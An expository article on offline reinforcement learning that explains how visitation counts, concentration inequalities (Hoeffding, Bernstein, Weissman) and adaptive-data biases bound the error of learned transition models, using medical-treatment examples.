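# Sample counts and dataset coverage as measures of model uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning

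## Learning from a fixed dataset, and the kinds of error in a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts its rule. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program has to derive its rule using only a fixed set of records of past decisions and their results.

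The approach appeals most where mistakes harm people. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where a half-trained program could not be allowed to treat patients, but records already exist of what physicians chose and what followed. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add online education and recommendation systems. Simulation is a poor substitute for real interaction there, because students and customers are hard to simulate accurately.

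A learned rule has more evidence behind some choices than others. The simplest measure of that evidence is how often the records contain a given action in a given situation. How useful this count is depends on where the errors in a learned model come from, which takes some notation to explain.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually formalise the problem as a Markov decision process. It has S states (the situations that can arise), A actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action. In the medical example, a state is a patient's symptoms and test results, an action is a treatment, and the reward might be 1 for each week in good health.

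The last component is the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, in which case no discounted total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This quantity is called the effective horizon, and it measures how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

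A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards when the program starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a pair to the values of the states that may follow it:

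Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

Here V^π(s′) is the average of Q^π(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π might choose. For the best possible policy, the average gives way to a maximum:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

If P and r are known, value iteration can solve this second equation. It starts from an arbitrary guess for Q*, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge quickly. The best policy then takes the action with the highest Q* in each state. Finding this policy requires only computation when P and r are known, so the statistical difficulty of offline learning comes from having to estimate P.

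### Records, counts and the empirical model

The dataset consists of N transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken in it, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the recorded actions. It may be unknown, and it may be a mixture, as in hospital data, where it combines the habits of many physicians. The visitation count n(s, a) of a state-action pair is the number of transitions in the dataset in which action a was taken in state s.

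Counting also gives the most direct estimate of the transition probabilities. Write n(s, a, s′) for the number of those transitions that end in s′. The empirical model is then

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

If 20 recorded patients in state s received treatment a and 14 of them recovered, the estimated chance of recovery is 0.7. The reward r can likewise be estimated by averaging the recorded rewards, though Chen and colleagues assume rewards are known because estimating them adds only moderate difficulty. Jiang and Xie note that planning with P̂ as if it were the true P is called certainty equivalence.

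When n(s, a) = 0, the formula divides zero by zero, so P̂ is undefined. Chen and colleagues then give every next state the probability 1/S, solely to keep the row a valid probability distribution. These values carry no information about the pair, but a planning program uses them exactly as it uses a row estimated from ten thousand records.

Much of the theory also treats transitions as independent draws, although real records come in trajectories, where each transition starts in the state where the last one ended. Chen and colleagues point out that the analysis often extends to a single long trajectory. In practice, the assumption is more doubtful when the state description is incomplete. If the description omits a lasting characteristic of a patient, 20 records from that patient are weaker evidence than one record from each of 20 patients, although the count is the same.

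### Four sources of error

*Sampling error* is the gap between an estimate and the truth that comes from having finitely many samples. Suppose a treatment cures exactly half of the patients in some state, and the dataset holds four such cases. There is a 5/16 chance that at least three of them were cures, which would give an estimated cure rate of 0.75 or higher. Sampling error shrinks as records are added, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

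*Misspecification error* remains no matter how much data there is. It arises when the learner picks its estimate from a class of functions that doesn't contain the true one. For example, if a moderate dose of a drug works best, a straight line fitted to the effect of dose will still be wrong after a million patients. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021), which studies the online setting, quantifies this error with a bound ζ. For any value function V, some function in the class is within ζ of the one-step target r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) at every state-action pair. This misspecification adds an irreducible term to the paper's error bounds.

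If the listed states satisfy the Markov assumption, a table with a separate row for every pair avoids the problem, because it can hold any transition probabilities. In larger problems, the learner has to share parameters between pairs, which can have odd consequences. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes how a flawed transition model may generate states that never occur in the true environment, so that a planner weighs rewards in those states.

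*Error on pairs never observed* arises because the dataset contains no evidence about those pairs. If no physician in the records gave a certain drug to patients with failing kidneys, for example, every possible set of transition probabilities for that pair fits the dataset equally well. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, that limited data cannot uniquely identify the transition model. The program's estimate for the pair comes from a filler such as 1/S or from extrapolation by a fitted function, and its error can be any size the problem allows.

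*The environment's own randomness* limits prediction even for someone who knows P exactly. If a treatment cures half of all patients in a state, a physician who knows this still cannot predict whether the next one will recover. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, in contrast to epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy, and describes it as unavoidable even with infinite data. Confusing the two types can lead to the noisy-TV problem in online learning, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) discusses. An agent that earns a bonus for failed predictions can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable.

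The amount of randomness in outcomes depends partly on how the state is described. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, a genetic test might split the patients above into a group that nearly always recovers and a group that almost never does. But adding the test result to the state also splits the records, so 20 cases of one state-action pair become perhaps ten cases of each of two pairs.

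More data is thus guaranteed to remove epistemic uncertainty only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data sufficiently cover the input space and the learner has the capacity to represent the truth (*Epistemic Deep Learning*, 2025). Too few records produce sampling error, gaps in the data leave state-action pairs unobserved, and lack of capacity is misspecification.

A count measures sampling error more directly than it measures the other three kinds of error. It also identifies the unobserved pairs, since their count is zero, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the error there. It doesn't detect misspecification, because the straight line can stay just as wrong at a given dose even if the count there rises to a million. Nor does n(s, a) measure how random the outcome is. Randomness affects how much sampling error remains at a given count, so two pairs with equal counts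 can have quite different errors. If an action always leads to the same next state, a single record is enough to get P̂ exactly right, whereas a treatment that works half the time needs many records.

### Why overestimates persist offline

Sampling errors fall on both sides of the truth, but they do not cancel when the program chooses the action with the highest estimate, because this choice favours estimates that are too high. Suppose ten treatments each cure half of the patients, and the dataset holds four records for each treatment. The chance that at least one treatment shows a cure rate of 0.75 or more is about 98 per cent, and the program selects the treatment with the highest observed rate. Although each estimate is unbiased on its own, the highest one is nearly always too high.

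Uneven counts increase the risk of error, even when the dataset is large. Chen and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0. Each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds N − 1 records of the good action and one of the bad action. A program that picks the action with the higher average reward chooses the bad one with probability at least 0.075 for every N. The exact probability approaches about 0.16 as N grows, because the added records are all of the good action. Almost all the data come from optimal behaviour, but the program can still fail because its estimate for the bad action depends on a single noisy reward.

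The same selection can affect pairs with no records. Suppose every recorded treatment for a very sick patient led to further decline. The 1/S filler gives an untried treatment an equal chance of leading to every state, including the healthy ones, so a planner that uses P̂ without correction ranks the untried treatment first. Fitted models fail in a similar way. *RENEW* (2026) notes that a learned model is unreliable outside the region its data support, and that a policy planning in the model will exploit those unreliable transitions.

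Gaps in the dataset also cause errors in methods that learn Q directly, without a transition model. These methods fit Q(s, a) to the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that the maximum may fall on a pair (s′, a′) that never appears in the dataset. If Q overestimates the value of that pair, the target passes the error back to (s, a), which does appear in the data. The estimated value of a pair with a high count can therefore still be badly wrong because of an error at a later pair with a count of zero.

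Rezaeifar and colleagues call online learning self-correcting because a program that overrates an action will take it, receive a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. Offline, the mistaken choice adds no new data, so the error stays in the estimates and affects the next round of updates. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues that shows this effect. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard online learning algorithm, on fixed data from a simulated running task. The policy's actual return first improved, then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that it came from actions missing from the data rather than from sampling error.

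Copying the behaviour policy would keep the program mostly among familiar state-action pairs, but to do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently somewhere. Even copying carries some risk over many steps. Levine and colleagues cite a result for a learner that has the correct action for every recorded state. If the learner has a small error rate ε on such states, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as εH², because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the learner can follow its own policy and obtain correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as εH.

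Counts were first used to encourage exploration. Online methods such as the one in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) give rarely tried state-action pairs a bonus so that the program tries them. The bonus is commonly proportional to 1/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the pair has been tried. Offline methods turn this bonus into a penalty. For example, *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β/√n(s, a) from a pair's estimated Q-value, where β is a tuning constant and n is replaced by an approximate count.

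## Why error shrinks with the square root of the count

The square root in these bonuses and penalties comes from how averages behave. Suppose the outcomes of a single state-action pair are numbers between 0 and 1, such as a reward of 1 for each patient who recovers and 0 for each who does not. The dataset holds n outcomes for this pair, X₁, …, Xₙ, and their average X̄ estimates the true mean μ. An estimated transition probability P̂(s′ | s, a) is also an average of this kind, with each record of the pair counted as 1 if it ends in s′ and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and that n is fixed, although real records often violate both assumptions.

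### From variance to Hoeffding's inequality

Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n independent outcomes has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. The square root of this, σ/√n, is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between X̄ and μ. High and low outcomes partly cancel, so the random part of the sum grows only as √n while the divisor grows as n.

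For outcomes between 0 and 1, the standard deviation σ is at most 1/2, which it reaches when the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a treatment cures half of all patients, the estimated cure rate has a standard error of 0.25 after four patients and 0.05 after 100.

The standard error describes typical errors, but when a program compares thousands of pairs, the frequency of much larger errors also matters, and σ is usually unknown. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a sample average lies far from its expectation. One such bound, Hoeffding's inequality, requires only the range of the outcomes.

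The proof starts by choosing any λ > 0. The average exceeds μ by at least t exactly when exp(λ Σᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. Therefore

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λ Σᵢ(Xᵢ − μ))]

Because the outcomes are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n separate expectations, one for each outcome. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8). To see this, consider the logarithm of E[exp(λ(X − μ))] as a function of λ. At λ = 0, both its value and its slope are zero. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, and since the reweighted outcomes still lie between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4. Integrating twice gives λ²/8, and so

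P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²/8)

This is true for every positive λ. The choice λ = 4t makes the right-hand side smallest and reduces it to exp(−2nt²). The same argument applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of at least t in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the user accepts, and solving for t gives

t = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

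where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within t of the true mean, so t is the half-width of a confidence interval around X̄. If the outcomes range from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the half-width is (b − a) times as large.

At δ = 0.05 the formula comes to about 1.36/√n:

| Count n | Largest possible standard error | Hoeffding half-width, δ = 0.05 |
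|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0136 |

Halving the error takes four times the data, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times the data. Solving the formula for n gives 185 records for a half-width of 0.1, 738 for 0.05 and 18,445 for 0.01. The first few records narrow the half-width most. The fifth narrows it by about 0.07, and the 101st by less than 0.001.

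In general, no estimator can improve on this rate. Suppose a program has to decide whether a treatment cures 50 or 55 per cent of patients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily two distributions can be distinguished using data. For one record it is at most (0.55 − 0.5)²/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01, and it adds up over independent records, so 100 records give at most 1. A version of Fano's lemma in Chen and colleagues then implies that every decision rule has an error rate of at least 14 per cent in one of the two cases. Halving the gap between the cure rates cuts the divergence per record to a quarter, so it takes 400 records to reach the same total.

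### Many pairs at once

A 95 per cent guarantee for each pair is too weak for a program that picks the highest of many estimates. With 1,000 pairs, such a guarantee allows 50 failures on average.

The union bound solves this problem. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each of K pairs fails with probability at most δ/K, the chance that any fails is at most δ. Kevin Jamieson notes in his 2026 lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning that the only change to Hoeffding's formula is that log(2/δ) becomes log(2K/δ). With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the half-width rises from 0.136 for one pair to about 0.23 for 1,000 pairs and about 0.30 for a million.

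In Hoeffding's bound, t² grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs because the failure probability, 2 exp(−2nt²), falls so fast as t grows. Making failure a thousand times less likely adds only log(1000)/(2n) to t². A bound that fell more slowly would require much wider intervals. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a half-width of 1/(2√(nδ)). At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.22 for one pair, not much worse than Hoeffding's. Covering 1,000 pairs divides δ by 1,000 and raises the half-width to about 7, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

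A program can also use more data to restore the half-width of 0.136 that 100 records gave for a single pair. With 1,000 pairs, this takes about 290 records per pair. The number of records needed per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, but each pair needs its own records, so the total grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs.

### 1/√n and 1/n

The variance of the average is σ²/n, so squared errors shrink as 1/n. Errors in the units of the reward, including the standard error and the confidence half-width, shrink as 1/√n. Going from 4 records to 100 divides the variance by 25 but these errors by only 5. A penalty that matched Hoeffding's half-width at n = 4 but then shrank as 1/n would be 0.027 at n = 100, a fifth of the half-width there.

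Papers sometimes describe this relationship loosely. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, Kim and Oh (2023) use estimated counts to make a learned model more conservative. Their abstract describes the estimation error as "inversely proportional to the frequency of state-action pairs". Taken literally, this means four times as many records would cut the error to a quarter. For an average of noisy outcomes, they would cut it only to a half, so the phrase is best read as "error falls as the count rises".

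In some cases, error shrinks as 1/n. Suppose all 100 recorded patients recovered. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/100. The data therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent at the 5 per cent level, a much tighter limit than 0.136. Outcomes that nearly always agree have little variance, so Bernstein-type inequalities, which take variance into account, give tighter limits for them.

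### When the count depends on the outcomes

In the slides, Jamieson treats the counts as fixed and the samples as independent, and describes this as a stylised model. In real trajectories, the transitions at one step may influence those at later steps, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

The number of times a state-action pair occurs, n, can be random and may depend on the outcomes that the program averages. The Markov assumption limits this problem because earlier outcomes can affect whether the pair occurs again, but not what happens when it does.

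Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients. A physician tries it on one patient, tries it on a second only if the first recovers, and then stops. Half the time, the first patient does not recover and the estimated cure rate is 0. Otherwise, the second patient has an even chance of recovering, so the estimate is either 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.75. Across both cases, the estimate averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The count is 1 only when the first patient does not recover, so Hoeffding's inequality at n = 1 does not apply to the datasets in which n happens to be 1.

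*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that this kind of bias is general. The theorem covers rules that favour an option more the better its results so far, other things being equal. It also requires that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which other option it picks. Under these conditions, an option's average is never too high in expectation, and it is too low whenever the option's number of trials depends on its own results. The bias arises because an option with lucky early results gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the truth, while one with unlucky early results gets few further trials, so its average stays low.

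In the smallest example, the rule is to try two treatments once each and then repeat the one that did better. If the true cure rates are μ₁ and μ₂ and ties go to the first treatment, the first treatment's average has a bias of −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. When both treatments cure half of all patients, this is −1/16.

Stopping data collection once the results look good biases the sample mean upwards. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains that runs with good early results end while their average is still high, while runs with poor early results continue and their average moves back towards the true mean.

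A trajectory can have this effect without anyone deciding to stop. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a state that either repeats or gives way permanently to another. Suppose an illness has an even chance of ending each week and never returns. A record of m weeks then contains exactly one recovery, in the last week, so the estimated weekly chance of recovery is 1/m. On average, this estimate is log 2, or about 0.69, although the true chance is 0.5. Karabag and Topcu find that the bias from a single path can be as large as 0.22. In general, the bias arises when the possible next states differ in how likely they are to lead back to the original state.

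The upward bias is more dangerous for an offline program because the program selects high estimates. The downward bias can hide a good treatment that physicians gave up on too early.

Both biases matter mainly at low counts. Pooling the records of 100 patients with the illness above reduces the bias to about 0.0025, far below the standard error of about 0.035. But a large dataset can still contain low counts. Nie and colleagues simulated a rule that always chose the option with the highest average so far. After poor early results from the best option, the rule sometimes got stuck on a worse one, so the bias in the best option's average levelled off instead of disappearing.

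### Bounds that allow for a random count

One repair is to imagine that each pair has a list of outcomes, drawn independently in advance, and that the k-th visit to the pair reveals the k-th entry. Under the Markov assumption, this doesn't change the probability of any dataset. For any fixed m, the first m entries are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. The data collection method determines only how many entries from each list appear in the dataset.

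If the whole dataset has N transitions, n cannot exceed N, and a union bound over the N possible counts gives a half-width of √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)). This guarantee holds at every possible count simultaneously, so it holds at the count that occurs, even if that count depends on the outcomes. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width at n = 100 rises from 0.136 to about 0.25. Extending the union bound to cover 1,000 pairs raises it to about 0.31.

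Karabag and Topcu use the same idea without an upper limit on the count. They give each count m a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/m², so the shares have a finite sum even over infinitely many counts. For a single average, the half-width at n = 100 is then about 0.26. They conclude that the required amount of data is of the same order as for independent samples, despite the bias in the averages.

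Martingale bounds work with the sequence of outcomes directly. A martingale is a running total whose next change has expectation zero, given everything so far. The sum of the deviations Xₖ − μ is a martingale because each outcome has mean μ whatever came before. Chen and colleagues give the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds this sum after n steps by √(2 Σₖ Bₖ² log(2/δ)) if the k-th deviation is at most Bₖ in size. Setting each Bₖ to 1 and dividing by n gives √(2 log(2/δ)/n). This is twice Hoeffding's half-width, and versions that use the range of the outcomes remove the factor of two.

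The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows for dependence between outcomes but still requires n to be fixed in advance. Time-uniform bounds hold for all n at once, so they can handle both dependence and a count that isn't fixed in advance. A simple example is the union bound that gives each count m a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/m². It adds a multiple of log n inside the square root, which more refined bounds reduce to a multiple of log log n.

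Li and colleagues change the dataset so that the count cannot depend on the outcomes. They assume K independent trajectories of H steps each and split them into a main half and an auxiliary half. In the auxiliary half, they count how often each state occurs at each step. They reduce each count, N_aux, by 10√(N_aux log(HS/δ)), stopping at zero, and then draw the reduced number of transitions at random from the same state and step in the main half. The reduction makes it very likely that the main half contains enough transitions. Since the number to draw comes from separate trajectories, it is independent of the outcomes in the main half, and they can treat the drawn transitions almost as independent samples. Earlier versions of the same learning algorithm split the data into H parts instead of two.

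The reduction is severe at low counts. If HS = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, an auxiliary count of 10,000 falls to about 6,850, and any count below about 990 falls to zero. Li and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, so a practical method would not have to discard as many samples.

Their procedure also assumes that trajectories are independent. It allows for dependence within one patient's record, but not between patients, as when a physician changes treatment because of earlier patients' results. A bound that holds at every count covers both cases. Neither approach helps if the state description is incomplete.

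### How to read the half-width

Hoeffding's half-width must hold for every distribution on the given range, so it is usually larger than necessary. If a treatment cures half of all patients, an estimate from 100 records misses by more than 0.136 only about 0.7 per cent of the time, although the bound allows 5 per cent. If the treatment cures 1 per cent of patients, the standard error is 0.01, but the half-width is still 0.136. Chen and colleagues call the inequality "often conservative", especially when the standard deviation is much smaller than the range.

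Knowing something about the environment can also reduce the error itself. Karabag and Topcu propose an estimator for environments where each action nearly always has the same result. It adds √n imaginary records of the most frequent outcome before computing the proportions. With 100 records, its mean squared error is lower than that of the plain average if the most likely outcome has a probability of at least about 0.83, because its lower variance outweighs its bias.

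The half-width also depends on δ. At n = 100, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it from 0.136 to 0.163. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, across the datasets the same process could have produced, at least a fraction 1 − δ would give an interval containing μ. It does not give the probability that μ lies in the interval from one particular dataset, which would require a prior distribution over μ.

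At n = 0 the formula divides by zero, so the only bound left comes from the known range. Chen and colleagues use this range to bound the error in the expected value of the next state. The estimate and the truth both lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so they cannot differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). Under a strict guarantee with 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the half-width for a mean reward between 0 and 1 is greater than 1 at every count up to 5, so the bound is no more informative about a pair with five records than about a pair with none.

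## Error in the transition model and its effect on a policy's value

Hoeffding's half-width bounds the error of one average. For each state-action pair, the empirical model contains S averages, one for every possible next state. A planner uses these averages only in the sum Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′), the estimated value of the next state, abbreviated P̂V. The error in this sum is (P̂ − P)V.

A program could therefore be designed to estimate every next-state probability accurately, or only to make P̂V accurate. Suppose a treatment leads to any of 50 next states with equal probability, and the dataset has 100 records of it. On average, about seven of the 50 states don't appear in the records, so their probability under P̂ is zero. The absolute errors in the 50 probabilities add up to about 0.54 on average, out of a possible 2. But for any value function V chosen in advance, P̂V has a standard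 error of at most 5 per cent of V's range, because the errors in the separate probabilities largely cancel in the sum.

### Bounding the whole distribution

The sum of the absolute errors, Σ_s′ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|, is the L1 distance between the two distributions. Half of it is the total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between P̂ and P in the probability of any set of next states.

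This second description leads to a bound named after the information theorist Tsachy Weissman. For a single set of next states, P̂ gives the share of records that end in the set, which is an ordinary average. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds the true probability by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). S states have 2^S subsets, so by the union bound the chance that any subset fails is at most 2^S exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, solving for t and doubling the result gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

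‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ √((2/n) log(2^S/δ))

The number of subsets is exponential in S, so the logarithm equals S log 2 + log(1/δ), and the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to S. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side stays above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, until the dataset holds 349 records of the same state-action pair.

The actual error can grow with S, not just the bound on it. When all next states are equally likely and each appears in at least a few records, the typical L1 error grows roughly as √(S/n). If only k states are known to be possible after a state-action pair, k can replace S for that pair.

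An L1 bound also limits the error in P̂V, which is at most the total variation distance (half the L1 distance) times the range of V. With S = 50, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the L1 distance is at most 0.87, so the error is at most 0.43 times the range. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the values of the recorded next states lowers this to 0.136 times the range. Matching that with the L1 bound would take about 1,020 records.

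The L1 bound holds for every V at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. If V is 1 on the states whose probability P̂ overestimates and 0 on the others, the error in P̂V equals the total variation distance.

### A finite class of candidate models

If the learner can restrict P to a list of candidates, the length of the list takes over the role of 2^S. Kim and Oh use a bound of this kind to justify their count-based penalty. Let M be a finite class of transition models and |M| the number of models in it. For a given pair, let P̂ be the maximum likelihood fit, the model in M that makes the recorded next states most probable. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

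TV(P̂, P) ≤ √(2 log(|M|/δ) / n)

where TV is the total variation distance at that pair. One way to prove this is to ask how often a wrong model fits the records at least as well as the true one. Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the likelihood ratio, shows that a model at distance t from P does so with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). A union bound over the |M| models then gives the result.

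The argument works only if P is in the model class, so it does not cover misspecification error. Kim and Oh also fit the model at each state-action pair using only that pair's records. This lets them adapt a theorem by Agarwal and colleagues on the average squared error over the fitted data, because when all the data come from one pair, the average is the squared error at that pair. However, the neural networks in their experiments share parameters across pairs and are not chosen from a finite class known to contain P. The theorem therefore supports a penalty that shrinks as 1/√n, but it does not determine how large the penalty should be.

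With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound at n = 100 is 0.445. This is slightly worse than the 0.43 that Weissman's bound gives for 50 states, but it stays at 0.445 when there are a million states.

Total variation distance is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative when n is below 2 log(|M|/δ). In the example, this threshold is 19.8, so the pair needs at least 20 records. Kim and Oh give the threshold as √(2 log(|M|/δ)), which would be about 4.5. This is a mistake, because with five records the formula gives 1.99, almost twice the largest possible distance. The mistake does not affect their later results, which use the smaller of 1 and the formula's value.

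A second gap is that the failure probability δ covers one pair, but Kim and Oh apply the bound at every pair a policy visits. If the policy can visit 1,000 pairs, a union bound replaces δ with δ/1,000, which loosens the bound and raises the minimum from 20 records to 34.

### Bounding only the effect on expected value

If V is chosen without looking at the pair's records, P̂V is the average of n independent values, one for each recorded next state. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with the range of V in place of 1, and the bound no longer depends on S.

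Hoeffding's inequality allows for next states split evenly between the best and worst possible values. In most problems, the states that can follow an action have more similar values. A week of treatment may leave a patient slightly better or slightly worse, even if the full range of V runs from death to lasting health. Bernstein's inequality makes use of this. Let σ be the standard deviation of V(s′) under P, let B be the range of V, and let L = log(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

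|(P̂ − P)V| ≤ σ√(2L/n) + BL/(3n)

The first term shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, but with σ in place of the range. The second term accounts for rare next states with extreme values and shrinks faster, as 1/n.

Suppose V lies between 0 and 100, σ is 5, n is 100 and L is 3.7, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 13.6, and Bernstein's gives 1.36 + 1.23, or about 2.6. Chen and colleagues state Bernstein's inequality with 2/3 instead of 1/3 in the second term, which gives about 3.8.

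Since σ is unknown in practice, the empirical Bernstein inequality replaces it with the standard deviation under P̂. In the form that Chen and colleagues quote, the second term becomes 7BL/(3(n − 1)), seven times as large as in the formula above. The table uses the same range, standard deviation and L throughout.

| Count n | Hoeffding | Bernstein, σ known | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
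| 10 | 43.0 | 16.6 | over 100 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Up to a count of about 50, the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than Hoeffding's. With few records, the dataset can easily miss a rare disaster, and then the observed standard deviation is too small. The bound's large second term allows for this.

A standard deviation of 5 on a scale of 100 is not an especially favourable assumption. Consider a deterministic policy that starts in a fixed state, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. The variance of its total discounted reward is the sum over all steps t of γ^(2t+2) times the expected variance of V^π(s′) at that step. The total reward lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. The weights γ^(2t+2) add up to about 49, so the weighted average of the one-step variances is at most about 51, a standard deviation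 of about 7. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation of 50 at every step. Li and colleagues find that switching from a Hoeffding to a Bernstein form reduces the data their method needs by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ).

### When the value function comes from the same data

Both inequalities require V to be independent of the pair's records. Value iteration violates this condition because it computes its estimate V̂ from P̂. If a pair's records include too many transitions to some state s′, the excess can raise the values of states that lead to the pair, and some of those states may also be possible successors of the pair. The error in P̂ is then correlated with V̂.

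Weissman's bound avoids the problem by covering every V, but this introduces the factor S. Another solution uses fresh data in each round of value iteration, so that the V̂ from one round is independent of the P̂ in the next. Rashidinejad and colleagues took this approach in an earlier analysis of the algorithm that Li and colleagues study. It needs at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With 100 rounds, a pair with 1,000 records has about ten per round, so the half-width is ten times what it would be if every round used all 1,000.

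Li and colleagues use all the records in every round and handle the dependence with a leave-one-out argument. Its central observation is that the records of actions taken in state s influence the values of all other states only through one number, V̂(s). The proof has four steps:

1. Take the empirical model and replace state s with an absorbing state, one that the program can never leave. Every action there earns a fixed reward u. The altered model uses none of the transitions recorded from s, so for a fixed u its value function is independent of P̂(· | s, a).
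2. An absorbing state with reward u has value u/(1 − γ). Setting u = (1 − γ)V̂(s) therefore gives s its original value, V̂(s). The Bellman equations of the other states are unchanged, so the altered model has exactly the value function V̂. (The actual proof adds a small correction to u because the algorithm also subtracts a penalty.)
3. This particular u depends on the records from s, so the independence in the first step does not apply to it. Li and colleagues instead fix a grid of possible rewards in advance, spaced 1/N apart, where N is the size of the dataset. They apply a Bernstein-type bound to the value function at each grid point and combine the results with a union bound.
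4. Some grid point lies within 1/N of the required u. Its value function differs from V̂ by at most 1/((1 − γ)N), so the bound carries over to V̂ with a small correction.

With N = 10,000 and γ = 0.99, the grid has at most two million points and the final correction to V̂ is at most 0.01 on a scale of 100. The grid adds at most log(2,000,000), or about 14.5, to the logarithm in the bound, compared with 693 for Weissman's bound with 1,000 states.

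The argument treats the recorded transitions as independent once the counts are known, and its constants are large. In Chen and colleagues' version, with the same N and γ, δ = 0.05 and an observed standard deviation of 5, the error bound exceeds the range of V for any pair with fewer than about 490 records. In the original version by Li and colleagues, the threshold is about 1,400 records. The result therefore shows how the required data grow with the size of the problem, but a practical program would need smaller constants.

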